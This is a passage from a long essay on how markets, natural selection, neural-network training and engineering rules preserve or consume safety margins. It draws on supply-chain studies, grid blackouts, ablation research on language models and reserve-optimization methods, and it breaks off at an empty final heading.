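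When bad weather struck their suppliers, adopters' sales fell 8.6% further than other firms' did, and their employment fell 6.6% further. These figures come from Ortiz's preferred comparison, which covers only 172 firms. A comparison with more firms and fewer controls found much smaller differences that could be due to chance. Ortiz also had to locate each supplier by its headquarters, and a storm there may miss the supplier's factories.

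To estimate the effect on a whole economy, Ortiz built a model of firms that choose how much to order and whether to adopt just-in-time production. The modern economy in the model has 8.8% higher profits and about 7.8% higher output in normal times than a version that reflects the 1970s and 1980s. A supply disruption cuts the modern economy's output by 2.2% and the older economy's by only about 0.5%, but the modern economy still produces more. If the older economy normally produces 100 units, it makes 99.5 in the disruption, while the modern one makes about 105, down from 107.8. In this model, the stock that firms stopped holding was a safety margin, and total output was higher without it even during the disruption.

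The size of the trade-off depends on the model. An earlier version of the same paper, Ortiz (2022), compared the modern economy with one that had no just-in-time production. Firms in the modern economy were worth only 1.3% more, and its contraction was about 15% deeper. In the later version, the modern economy lost more than twice as much output as the economy it was compared with.

A firm's inventory can protect other firms too. When a supplier stops delivering, a customer with plenty of inventory can keep producing, so the shortage doesn't reach that customer's customers. Papadopoulos, Ojea-Ferreiro and Panzica (2026), in *Climate stress test of the global supply chain network*, simulated how shortages spread among about 74,500 real companies with more than 230,000 links between them. In each of 244 scenarios, a river flood cuts the output of the companies in its path until they recover.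 Customers of those companies use up their inventories and then reduce production too.

With lean inventories, 87% of the floods led to shortages that were still spreading or had not cleared when the simulation ended, compared with 72% with abundant inventories. Shortages began to spread rapidly within two months in most lean scenarios, but usually took more than a year to do so with abundant inventories. By that point, the network had lost 7.5% of its output in the worst lean scenario and 4% in the worst abundant one.

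These percentages are rough. Papadopoulos and colleagues had inventory data for only about 3% of the companies and drew values for the rest from the range in each industry. Companies in the model can't switch suppliers, which is reasonable for a few weeks but not for a year. The database also leaves out many suppliers, so the model probably makes firms look more fragile than they are.

A company that pays for an extra month of stock may save dozens of others from a shortage, but they don't pay it for this. In the first-order rule, B′(m) includes only the benefit to the company itself, so its owners will choose less stock than would be best for the whole supply chain. Holding extra stock resembles the restraint of a predator that leaves prey for its rivals, except that the company also gets some of the benefit.

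### Reserves that firms do keep

Many firms hold considerable margins without the state telling them to. Lafrogne-Joussier (2025), in *Inventories, Diversification, and Trade Vulnerabilities*, found that French manufacturers that import goods held about 50 days' worth of inputs at the end of 2019. Their stocks rose from 10% of the inputs available to them in 2018 to 16% in 2023, though inflation may have distorted the later figures. The smallest firms kept about 25% of their inputs in stock and the largest about 15%. The largest firms bought each imported product from an average of 4.5 countries, compared with one for the smallest, so they had apparently replaced some of their stock with a wider range of source countries as a margin.

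Some products with few suppliers look less vulnerable once firms' stocks are counted. Lafrogne-Joussier identified 174 products that French firms imported from two countries or fewer and that had few exporters worldwide. For 95 of them, the importing firms held at least a month of stock.

Firms also respond to danger by holding more stock. Ramesh, Athira and Rajeev report in *When climate risk rises, so do inventories* that firms in 89 countries held more inventory where climate risk was higher. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, affected manufacturers increased their stocks, according to a study of more than 13,000 firms described in an LSE article. The extra stock reduced their return on sales by 17.5% to 23.1% between 2013 and 2017.

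Whether extra stock helps in a crisis is less clear. Research described by VoxEU found that inventories helped firms through China's lockdown in early 2020, while buying from several countries did not. Swink, Kovach and Roh (2025), in *Inventory and Supply Chain Planning Systems as Drivers of Supply Chain Resilience*, studied manufacturers over the whole pandemic and found no evidence that those with excess inventory coped better. Firms that used software to plan their supplies lost less and recovered faster. Both results could be right, because a month of parts can cover a lockdown of a few weeks but may be little use against two years of changing demand. If so, some of the stock that lean firms gave up would not have protected them.

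Interest in reserves seems to fade as a crisis recedes. In a survey after the pandemic, McKinsey's *Supply chain inventory inertia* found that 46% of respondents expected to reduce or abandon their risk buffers, while 7% planned to hold more stock. O'Trakoun (2026) reported that by May 2026, conflict in the Middle East had helped push measures of global supply-chain stress back to levels last seen in 2022. The survey respondents may not have made the cuts they expected. But firms that build reserves after one disruption and run them down before the next would resemble populations that lose their protection during long gaps between catastrophes.

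Bankruptcy removes many badly run firms. About half of new American businesses close within five years, though not all of them fail for lack of money. A firm that can't cover a slow month or a late payment will soon face one, and its owners will bear most of the loss. This selects strongly for firms with enough cash to handle ordinary fluctuations, much as natural selection favors kidneys that can handle a large meal.

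For rarer dangers, lenders, insurers and regulators often set the margin. Banks require borrowers to keep their debts below an agreed multiple of earnings, and insurers charge more for a warehouse without sprinklers. European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Such rules give firms a reason to keep margins that they might not keep for profit alone. The capital rule would hardly be necessary if competition already led insurers to hold that much.

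### The Texas blackouts of 2021

The 2021 Texas power failure, Vardi's example of efficiency without resilience, shows that what helps a firm survive can be very different from what keeps the whole system working. Texas power companies compete to sell electricity, and in 2021 the market paid them mainly for the electricity they delivered and very little for being ready to deliver it. A similar cold spell had frozen power plants and caused blackouts in February 2011. Federal regulators then recommended better winter protection, but the state didn't require it, and many plants froze again in 2021.

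The grid operator cut off millions of homes to keep supply and demand in balance, and later said the grid had been less than five minutes from a collapse that could have lasted weeks. Texas health officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm in their final count. Yet most of the companies that owned the frozen plants stayed in business. Brazos Electric, a cooperative that supplied power to smaller ones, was among the companies that went bankrupt, after facing bills of about $2 billion for electricity during the storm. Texas later allowed utilities to borrow billions of dollars to cover the storm's costs and repay it through customers' bills over decades.

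The market seems to have given owners a strong reason to protect their plants. Regulators held the wholesale price at its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for most of four days, compared with a usual price of a few tens of dollars. A 500-megawatt plant that ran for 80 hours at the cap would have earned $360 million. If such a storm comes every ten years, that averages $36 million a year, enough to pay for extensive insulation.

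But the price was so high because so many other plants had failed. If every owner had prepared for the cold, there would have been little or no shortage, and at $50 per megawatt-hour the same 80 hours would have brought in $2 million. Winter protection therefore becomes less profitable for an owner as more rivals install it. Competition can support some protected plants, but the incentive weakens before there are enough of them to prevent a blackout.

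A well-prepared plant could also fail because of other companies' decisions. Gas wells and pipelines froze, and some lost power in the blackouts, which left gas-fired plants short of fuel. No single owner could buy enough protection to keep the grid running. In June 2021 the Texas legislature required power plants to prepare for winter and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, so owners now have a reason to keep that margin even if their rivals do the same.

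## What training rewards, and what happens to margins under it

When a neural network makes a mistake in training, the training algorithm adjusts its parameters and continues, so the network faces no danger like bankruptcy for a power company or death for an animal. Natural selection, by contrast, eliminates the carriers of unsuccessful types. Even so, several researchers have found that the two processes produce change in much the same way. If they are right, what happens to safety margins in machine learning depends mostly on the objective that developers choose.

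### Gradient descent as a kind of selection

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, says a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles the ones just before it. This definition doesn't mention populations or reproduction, and Arthur's example is a single combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters. Someone who spins every wheel once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit a particular phrase, but someone who leaves each wheel alone once it shows the right letter would finish in about ten minutes.

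Arthur counts stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, as cumulative selection. Each step uses a random sample of the training data, so the parameters vary. The parameters usually change quickly while the network makes large errors and slowly once its errors are small, so good parameter values last longer. Because the steps are small, each set of values is similar to the last.

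The definition fits training only loosely. Training steps follow the slope of the loss, so they are not purely random. Arthur concedes this and compares it to selective breeding. Bad parameters can also persist, because the slope can be almost flat where the loss is still high. The larger problem for safety margins is that only parameter values persist in this sense, and a network with very stable parameters can still destroy the machine it controls. Arthur also notes that the definition assumes the system does not go extinct.

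Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, made a more exact comparison. They trained a single network by mutation:

1. Add a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every parameter.
2. Calculate the resulting change in the loss, ΔU.
3. Keep the mutation if the loss has not risen. If it has, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β makes the rule stricter.
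4. Repeat.

When mutations are very small, the average of many independent runs provably follows gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. A stricter rule, which rejects every mutation that raises the loss, gives a version of gradient descent in which the average step has the same length however steep the slope is. In a simulation of this rule, the average of 100 runs of a network with 7,489 parameters almost exactly matched the network that gradient descent produced.

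The proof doesn't cover large mutations or populations whose members interact, and natural selection involves both. It does show that trial and error can lead to the same place as calculated slopes when both use the same loss. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, reaches a broader but weaker conclusion. He writes the change in both evolving traits and trained parameters as

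change = metric × force + bias + noise.

In Frank's equation, the force is usually the slope of performance, and the metric determines how readily each trait or parameter responds to it. Under natural selection, the metric is the variation in the population, so a trait that doesn't vary can't respond. In simple gradient descent, the metric is a constant. Frank presents the equation as a way of describing change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so it can't predict that training and selection will have the same results. In both natural selection and ordinary training, the direction of improvement comes from the measure of performance, and the two differ most in that measure.

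| | Natural selection | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Heritable differences within a population | Successive changes to one network's parameters |
| What lasts | Types that leave more surviving offspring | Changes that lower the loss on sampled data |
| What the average covers | All carriers of a type in a generation, with growth compounding over generations | Training examples or episodes, whose scores add up |
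| Effect of a fatal failure | The victim has no more offspring | One episode has a lower score |

### Rare disasters in an average

Suppose a developer uses simulated flights to train a controller for a delivery drone. Each flight earns about 100 points. Keeping a tenth of the battery in reserve lowers the score by 1 point, because the drone can carry fewer parcels, but prevents a crash in a strong headwind. If such winds occur on 2% of flights and a crash loses 100 points, the reserve saves an average of 2 points per flight. Training will favour it, for the same reason that hospital managers keep spare beds for ordinary fluctuations in demand.

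If the reserve is useful only in a storm that strikes one flight in a million, it saves an average of 0.0001 points per flight, and the controller with the highest average score doesn't keep it. To protect the reserve, the developer would have to raise the penalty for a crash above a million points.

Even a penalty of 10 million points may have no effect, because the controller may never meet the storm. The probability that 100,000 training flights include no storm is

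(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.905.

In about 90% of training runs, the controller therefore scores higher without the reserve. In most of the other runs, a single storm raises the estimated penalty to 100 points per flight, ten times the true average. The estimate is correct when averaged over many runs but badly wrong in each one. The developer would need about 3 million flights to have a 95% chance of including at least one storm.

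Natural selection has the same problem in small populations, where too few individuals meet a rare danger. Simulating 100 million flights would give the drone's developer as much evidence as selection gets from one generation of 100 million bacteria.

An event that doesn't happen in training can't affect the gradient directly. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for reinforcement learning, in which each attempt affects the update in proportion to its reward. They are interested in rare successes, so they propose giving more weight to reward levels that a model seldom reaches. In theory, a level that the model exceeds with probability p gets 1/p times its usual weight. With only N attempts to learn from, the factor is

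(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p,

which is never more than N. If p is one in a million and the model makes 1,000 attempts, the factor is about 1,000 instead of a million. Reweighting therefore can't fully make up for a sample that is too small. This method also does almost nothing about rare disasters, because a drone that crashes once in a million flights beats the score for a crash nearly every time. For that level, p is close to 1, and so is the factor.

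Models that learn from labelled examples have a similar problem. In *Evolution-Inspired Sample Competition for Deep Neural Network Optimization*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary training gives every example the same weight, so common patterns can overwhelm rare ones. Suppose an event happens once in a million cases, but a model predicts once in a billion. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, and this thousandfold error raises the average loss by only about 0.000006. Zheng and colleagues make the examples compete and then change their weights, but only examples already in the data can compete.

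### Discounting and restarting

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards. With a discount factor γ, a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value. If γ is 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps ahead counts for about 0.004% of its value. For a controller that makes one decision a second, 1,000 steps take about 17 minutes.

As with a firm, discounting makes survival matter less but doesn't remove its value. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step until a failure, which happens with probability p after each step. The value of its future is

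1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and no danger, an agent that earns one point per step has an expected discounted return of 100 points. A safeguard that removes all danger but takes 1% of every reward reduces this to 99. The safeguard is worth having only if the chance of the agent's run ending at each step would otherwise be above about 1 in 9,800. If γ is 0.9999, the threshold falls to about one in a million. The agent therefore has reason to protect its survival even when the reward function doesn't include it, but the discount factor limits how rare a danger it has reason to guard against.

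Training also restarts after failures. When a simulated drone crashes, the simulator gives the same controller a new drone. Suppose a shortcut raises the score by 5% but destroys the drone on 1% of flights, which then score nothing. The average score still rises by about 4% (1.05 × 0.99 ≈ 1.04), so training favours the shortcut. An operator with a single irreplaceable drone would complete an average of 99 flights and then earn nothing more. For a company with thousands of cheap drones, the average might be the right measure. The company can reasonably treat the loss of one drone as replaceable, as restarting does, but not a fault that could destroy the whole fleet.

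### Objectives that count disasters

Developers can address much of this by changing the objective to include a large penalty for any failure that ends an episode, as in the drone example. However, some training methods discard the penalty's size. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) compare 30 trial versions of a model at a time and convert their rewards to z-scores, the number of standard deviations each lies from the group's average. If 29 versions earn the same reward and one crashes, its z-score is −√29, or about −5.4, whether the penalty is a thousand points or a billion. The strict selection rule in Whitelam and colleagues' proof also ignores the size of the harm, because it rejects slightly harmful and disastrous mutations alike.

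Another option is conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. A developer might train the drone to do as well as possible on its worst 1% of flights. If a crash in the freak storm loses 100,000 points, the reserve saves an average of 0.1 points per flight, less than the 1 point lost by keeping it. Over the worst 1% of flights, it saves an average of 10 points, so training on this objective favors keeping it. But the controller then learns directly from only about 1,000 of every 100,000 flights, and there is still a 90% chance that none of the 100,000 includes the storm.

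Where gains compound, as they do for an investment fund, developers can train for long-run growth by maximizing the average logarithm of each period's growth factor. This objective is the counterpart of geometric mean fitness, and in the earlier example of a shared catastrophe it would favour the slower, better protected type B. It rules out any strategy with a known chance of losing everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It suits a fund better than a drone, whose deliveries add up instead of multiplying. It also doesn't protect against a ruinous event that is missing from the training data, unless the developers add it.

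Developers can fix the sampling problem by making disasters more common in simulation. If they put the storm in 1% of flights and count each of those flights at a ten-thousandth of its normal weight, 100,000 flights will include about 1,000 storms and the expected average will still be correct. They have to know about the storm and simulate it accurately, whereas natural selection works without such knowledge. Developers who have that knowledge can penalize lethal events in training as directly as selection does, or more severely. But the usual average-reward objective protects against rare disasters only if they appear in training and their penalty is large enough.

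### Training on altered copies

Evolution strategies are a useful test of whether the objective matters more than the method. They make many randomly altered copies of a network, score each copy, and move the original in the directions that scored well. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, pointed out that this maximizes the average score of the copies,

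J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)],

where θ is the original's parameters, ε is random noise, σ is the size of the changes and f is the score. Ordinary gradient training maximizes f(θ) itself. In one demonstration, the score rose towards the middle of a two-dimensional map but dropped to zero in a small hole at the centre. With large enough changes, the method put the original in the hole, the worst place on the map, because most of the copies then landed on the high ground around it.

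Lehman and colleagues also trained networks to make a simulated humanoid walk, then randomly changed each network's roughly 167,000 parameters. Networks trained with evolution strategies kept much more of their performance than those trained with a gradient method, because the evolution strategies objective averages performance over altered copies of the network. Networks from a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best individuals and mutates them, tolerated the changes least, even though that algorithm resembles natural selection more closely.

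More recent work on small controllers partly supports this. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, measured how far they could change a controller's parameters before half of the altered versions failed. Controllers trained with evolution strategies tolerated larger changes than those trained with PPO, a common gradient method, in every setting. Those trained with a genetic algorithm generally came second, ahead of PPO, so the genetic algorithm's poor result in the humanoid test doesn't hold for every task and version of the algorithm.

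Tolerance to damage can reduce performance. On a simulated running robot, gradient methods reached higher scores than either evolutionary method. Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to finely tuned solutions, which gradient methods can find but evolution strategies smooth over. An objective that includes the performance of damaged copies can therefore preserve a margin that lowers the best possible score, making it a protected margin.

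It is less clear whether this applies to large language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied evolution strategies to models with billions of parameters, using groups of only 30 copies, and reports more consistent results across different models than reinforcement learning.

Dailey and colleagues then used the method to train 7-billion-parameter models on small Sudoku puzzles and an arithmetic game. Partway through, all 30 copies scored worse than the original. The original still kept improving, because some copies scored better than others and averaging over them showed which directions helped.

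Before this training, random changes of the size used in training hardly affected the model's average score. After 100 rounds they consistently lowered it, and after 500 rounds they lowered it more. One likely reason is that a model that can't yet solve the puzzles already scores too low for changes to reduce its score much. Still, training on altered copies did not make the model tolerate alterations of that size. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models trained this way can also lose abilities they already had.

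A network that tolerates changes to its parameters does not necessarily keep physical reserves. The drone's controller might work perfectly with a tenth of its parameters altered and still land the drone with an empty battery on every flight. Evolution strategies average performance over altered networks rather than over environmental conditions such as storms. Lehman and colleagues speculated that tolerance to altered parameters might bring tolerance to other kinds of disturbance.

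### Spare parts inside networks

Networks trained with ordinary gradient methods can also survive damage. In many of them, information can bypass each block of layers, so removing one block does little harm, according to earlier research summarized in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026). In language models, later components partly restore the output when researchers disable an earlier one, an effect called self-repair.

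Some of these components look useless until something else fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. When the experimenters disabled one head at a time, eight heads that earlier researchers had identified as backups ranked near the bottom in importance. Once they disabled the three main heads for the task, the backups ranked near the top. Yeast genes that seem idle in rich medium were misleading in the same way.

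A backup of this kind may be active all the time rather than held in reserve. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models as they judged whether statements were true. They gradually weakened an important component's signal instead of deleting the component. A reserve that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, but 68 of the 81 components they tested responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of those 68, 52 pushed against the main signal. When the main signal weakens, these components push against it less, so the model's output falls less than it otherwise would, even though no reserve has switched on.

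*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found that weaker suppression of the right answer explains only part of how models compensate for damage. The team gave models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They then disabled the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that did most to retrieve the name. Other components made up for 0.97 logits (the units in which a model scores possible next words) of the lost score. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, and larger contributions from the remaining components supplied 0.51. The two papers may still be compatible, because Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether those larger contributions also grow in proportion to the damage.

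Gupta and colleagues found that self-repair was weaker in larger models. They compared six models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. After equal damage of 0.5 logits, the smallest model recovered completely, while the largest still lost about 0.38 logits. They suggest that small models first overshoot the right answer and then suppress the excess, whereas large ones need less correction. If so, the weaker repair doesn't show that larger models had used up their spare capacity. Their evidence is only a correlation, and the comparison covers a single task.

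### Whether this redundancy is a counterexample

Spare capacity inside a network would count against the margin-consumption thesis only if it used something that could otherwise lower the loss, training could remove it, it didn't help lower the loss, and it persisted. It fails the first condition most clearly. Developers fix the number of layers and parameters before training begins, and the loss doesn't fall when a layer becomes idle. An idle layer wastes electricity, but the training objective doesn't include electricity use. A backup head might take up room that another function could use, though nobody has shown that this raises the loss.

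Many developers penalize parameters indirectly through weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If it removes 0.003% per step, a parameter that doesn't affect the loss falls to about 5% of its original size after 100,000 steps. One that stays large is probably lowering the loss. Weight decay can also favor duplication, because the usual penalty depends on the square of each parameter. One connection of strength 1 has a penalty of 1, while two identical connections of strength 0.5 do the same job with a total penalty of 0.5, so weight decay protects the duplicate, which serves as a margin.

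The other conditions are also doubtful. Training can shrink parameters towards zero but can't delete a layer. An attention head that looks idle on sentences about Mary and John may be useful on other kinds of text in the training data, and a component that suppresses overshoot is used in normal operation, so it isn't spare. Developers also stop training at a set budget, so longer training might have removed some of the redundancy in the finished model.

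A better test comes after training, when developers compress a model to save memory and electricity by storing its parameters less precisely or deleting some of them. Spare capacity uses the resources they are now trying to save, and they do remove it. They usually judge the result by benchmark scores, but self-repair can hide the damage. In the smallest model that Gupta and colleagues compared, crudely compressing ten heads cut their direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. The researchers also cite a test in which compression degraded 18.7% of a model's active internal features even as its average prediction of text improved, and earlier work in which compression disproportionately harmed performance on rare examples. Developers who keep compressing until average scores fall can therefore use up a network's tolerance for further damage, along with abilities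 that matter only in unusual cases.

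## Margins that designers can set in advance

Engineering's greatest advantage over natural selection is that it can protect people from a danger before anyone has died of it. Developers who compress a network can decide beforehand which rare cases it must still handle, and reject any version that fails on them. A civil engineer can work out what an unprecedented flood would do to a planned dam, and make the design higher. Natural selection favours protection against a danger only after the danger has killed some of the organisms without it.

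### Specified safety factors

The simplest way to set a margin in advance is to specify a minimum safety factor. *Factors of safety* (Dr. Drang, 2025) gives the example of a steel rope that breaks at 103,400 pounds and has a planned load of 20,000, for a safety factor of about 5.2. A hanging rope can fail in essentially one way, but a beam can bend permanently, twist sideways, buckle in one spot or come apart at a joint, and the designer has to calculate a separate factor for each.

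Structural engineers now usually split the factor in two, because they know more about the strength of steel than about what people will put on a floor. American codes multiply a building's own weight by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, and count only 90% of a steel beam's calculated bending strength. Suppose an office floor weighs 60 pounds per square foot and has to carry another 50. Then

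1.2 × 60 + 1.6 × 50 = 152, and 152 / 0.9 ≈ 169.

The heaviest planned load is 110 pounds per square foot, and the beams need a calculated strength of 169, so the safety factor is about 1.54. Designers can know that this margin is useful before any office is overloaded.

### Surviving the loss of any one component

Grid engineers apply a similar idea to whole networks through the N−1 rule, which requires a grid with N components to keep working with any one of them missing. The North American version is *TPL-001-5.1*, a planning standard from NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for the continent's grids. It requires planners to simulate the loss of each generator, circuit and transformer, and to show that the system stays stable and the failure doesn't cascade to other components. They can do this for a line that has never failed or hasn't been built yet.

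The standard is less strict about double failures. If a grid loses one generator and then a second after operators have adjusted the system, it must still supply its customers. If it loses two circuits in the same way, operators may cut some customers off, provided the failure doesn't cascade. One reason to allow this is that a grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses but 499,500 possible pairs, and protecting customers against every pair would take a lot of equipment that would almost never be used.

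### Chance constraints and robust optimization

Some dangers don't come as a list of components. Wind power can fall short of its forecast by any amount, so planners instead limit the probability of running out of reserve. Let r be the reserve in megawatts, c its price per megawatt and D a sudden shortfall in supply. A chance-constrained problem is then

minimize c·r, subject to P(D > r) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest risk of a shortage that the planners will accept.

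Suppose the shortfall in any hour follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 400 MW, and planners accept a 1% chance that it exceeds the reserve. The shortfall is more than 2.33 standard deviations above average 1% of the time, so the cheapest reserve that meets the rule is about 930 MW. At $10 per megawatt for each hour, that reserve costs $9,300 an hour. Cutting the risk to 0.1% requires about 1,236 MW, which costs about a third more. *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Curtailment and Reserves from Wind Power* (2016) applies this type of constraint to a whole network, where planners decide a day ahead how much each plant will produce and how much reserve wind farms will provide.

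Robust optimization does without probabilities. Planners choose a set of possible shortfalls, U, and require that

r ≥ D for every D in U.

The N−1 rule is a robust constraint in which U contains the loss of any one power station. If the largest station produces 1,000 MW, the reserve has to be 1,000 MW. If U also contains the loss of any two stations and the second largest produces 800 MW, the reserve has to be 1,800 MW. Planners can also combine the methods, as in *A Robust Approach to Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Renewable Generation* (2015). A simple combination would keep the risk below 1% for every standard deviation between, say, 300 and 500 MW, which raises the reserve in the example to about 1,163 MW.

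### What an optimizer does with a limit

Suppose the operator in this example has always kept 1,500 MW of reserve out of habit, and now buys software that minimizes cost under the 1% rule. Each megawatt of reserve the software cuts saves $10 an hour, so it cuts 570 MW and stops at 930 MW, where any further cut would break the rule. It removes only the part of the margin that the rule doesn't protect, as the margin-consumption thesis predicts.

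The optimizer would stop cutting reserve before it reached the required minimum if the objective included a large enough penalty for shortages. If the operator had to pay $10,000 for every megawatt-hour it failed to supply, the optimal reserve would be the level at which the price of reserve equals the penalty multiplied by the chance of needing one more megawatt. With reserve priced at $10, that chance would be 10/10,000, or 0.1%, and the software would keep 1,236 MW even without the requirement. With a penalty of only $500, it would choose about 822 MW, and the requirement would raise that to 930 MW. The final reserve is the larger of the amount that is optimal under the objective alone and the amount the constraint requires.

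A constraint also protects only what its wording covers. The 1% rule treats a shortage of 10 MW and one of 10,000 MW as the same violation, so the software would accept a slightly cheaper plan that made rare shortages far larger, as long as it made them no more likely. The rule doesn't cover spare transformers either, so if the operator keeps 20 in a warehouse because new ones take a year to arrive, software that also manages the warehouse will sell them.

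National Grid ESO, which ran Great Britain's grid, reported that on 9 August 2019 it was holding enough automatic reserve to replace 1,000 MW, the level its security standard required. Ofgem, the energy regulator, reported in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) that the largest single loss the standard required the reserve to cover was 969 MW. The safety factor for that loss was therefore about 1.03.

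Shortly before five o'clock, lightning struck a power line. An offshore wind farm's output fell by 737 MW, a gas plant's fell by 244 MW, and many small generators shut off, so the grid soon lost about 1,500 MW. Further losses brought the total to nearly 2,000 MW, and automatic switches cut off 1.15 million customers to protect the rest of the grid. Local networks restored everyone's power within 45 minutes.

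Ofgem found no breach by the operator that contributed to the blackout, but wrote that there had been "only a narrow margin for error". Part of that margin was missing, because providers whose reserve was due within ten seconds delivered 17% less than they should have. If the whole 1,000 MW had fallen short by as much, 830 MW would have arrived, too little even for the single loss that the rule covered. The operator's policy was also to count some likely failures of small generators only in risky conditions, such as bad weather, or when it judged that doing so was economic. Ofgem did not think that full delivery would have prevented the power cuts, because the losses far exceeded the reserve.

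### Google's Autopilot

Software now makes decisions like these in data centres. Each job on Google's internal computers has a memory limit, and the system may kill some of the job's tasks if it goes over. Engineers who set limits by hand tend to ask for more than the job needs. In *Autopilot*, Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) describe a program that sets the limits automatically. They compared four groups of 5,000 jobs over a month, counting a day as severe if a job lost at least four tasks or a seventh of its tasks, whichever was more, because it ran out of memory.

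| How the limit was set | Average share of memory unused | Severe days |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, enforced at once | 60% | 862 |
| By hand, enforced only when the machine runs short | 46% | 1,059 |
| Autopilot, simpler version | 31% | 142 |
| Autopilot, machine-learning version | 23% | 109 |

The machine-learning version left half as much memory unused as the better of the manual groups and had about a tenth as many severe days. This is consistent with spare capacity improving safety, because the unused memory in the manual groups was often in the wrong place. People changed the limits of 10,000 jobs only 334 times in a month. Autopilot changed limits a few hundred times more often per job, so it could add memory to a growing job before the job failed and take memory from a job that no longer needed it.

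The comparison is observational, and jobs that are hard to predict may have stayed under manual control. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot. Their unused memory fell from 75% to 20%. The number of days on which a job ran out of memory, summed across jobs, fell from 348 in the month before the switch to 48 in the month after. This sample includes only jobs that switched successfully, but comparing the same jobs before and after makes it hard to attribute the whole improvement to a difference between the groups.

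Autopilot's objective explains which margins it kept. For each possible limit L, the machine-learning version calculates

(weight × overruns) + (weight × underruns) + (a penalty if L differs from the last limit).

Overruns are measurements above the limit L and underruns are measurements below it, with recent ones counting for more. The program chooses the L with the lowest total, then adds a safety margin whose size also depends on past performance. Developers set the weights on overruns and underruns to reflect the money lost through failures and the money spent on machines. The objective therefore included running out of memory from the start, which protected the margin against it. The machine-learning version allowed more individual task failures than the simpler one (0.013 per task each day, compared with 0.002) because Google's jobs can tolerate losing an occasional task.

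The formula counts how often a job exceeds its limit but not by how much, and it uses only the demands in the job's own history. In the simpler version, a memory measurement generally loses half its weight every 48 hours, so one from two weeks ago counts for less than 1% as much as a new one. A surge that comes once a year would have almost no effect by the time it recurred. Google's engineers let users tell Autopilot to always keep enough room for a job to take over the work of a copy in another cluster if that whole cluster fails. The job's history might contain no such failure, so the optimizer would not keep that room unless somebody specified it.

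Google also used the memory that Autopilot released, which was equivalent to 1,708 machines for the 500 jobs that switched. Rzadca and colleagues write that tighter limits reduce how fast Google has to expand its infrastructure. The study measured failures of individual jobs, so it can't show whether the company as a whole became better or worse at handling a sudden surge in demand.

Other systems treat reliability as a constraint instead of a term in the objective. *Collective Autoscaling for Cloud Microservices* (2021) presents COLA, a program that rents as few computers as it can while keeping an application's response time below a target. Sachidananda and Sivaraman (2024) describe this approach as constrained optimization, which minimizes dollars spent subject to the limit on response time. COLA met the target in 53 of 63 tests, and in those tests it spent an average of 19.3% less than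 the next cheapest program. A program that has to learn how its actions affect a constraint can violate it by mistake, so designers who want the limit to hold need to leave room for the program's errors too.

### When the rule leaves something out

Designers can write constraints only for failures they have thought of. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes a pipe designed for smooth flow, which becomes extremely sensitive to vibration or slight roughness in its walls. Dr. Drang writes that the Tacoma Narrows bridge collapsed because its engineers hadn't understood what wind could do to it, and that Liberty ships, American cargo vessels of the Second World War, cracked because engineers hadn't understood how steel can become brittle. More strength against the expected loads would not necessarily have saved the bridge or the ships.

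The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a recent example. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the system had passed the N−1 test in all the operators' calculations that morning. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as the first to begin with voltage that was too high. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage rises too far. Many had been holding it down, so each disconnection pushed it up further and triggered more. Three large groups of generators with a combined output of about 2,010 MW shut down within 20 seconds, and the whole peninsula soon lost power.

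Spain's grid had an automatic defence that cut off customers in stages. This helps when there is too little generation, but it couldn't stop a blackout caused by high voltage, because cutting off customers leaves lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage further. Spain also had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but about 42% of the reactor capacity was still unconnected at 12:32. Those unconnected reactors would have counted as a margin in an inventory, but they didn't help because staff had to switch them on by hand and the collapse took only seconds.

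A general reserve gives some protection against surprises. A rope with a safety factor of 5.2 might survive corrosion that its designer never considered. The reserve helps when the unexpected danger strains the system in the same way as the expected ones. It didn't help in Spain, where spare generating capacity alone could not have lowered the voltage.

### When the model of rare events is wrong

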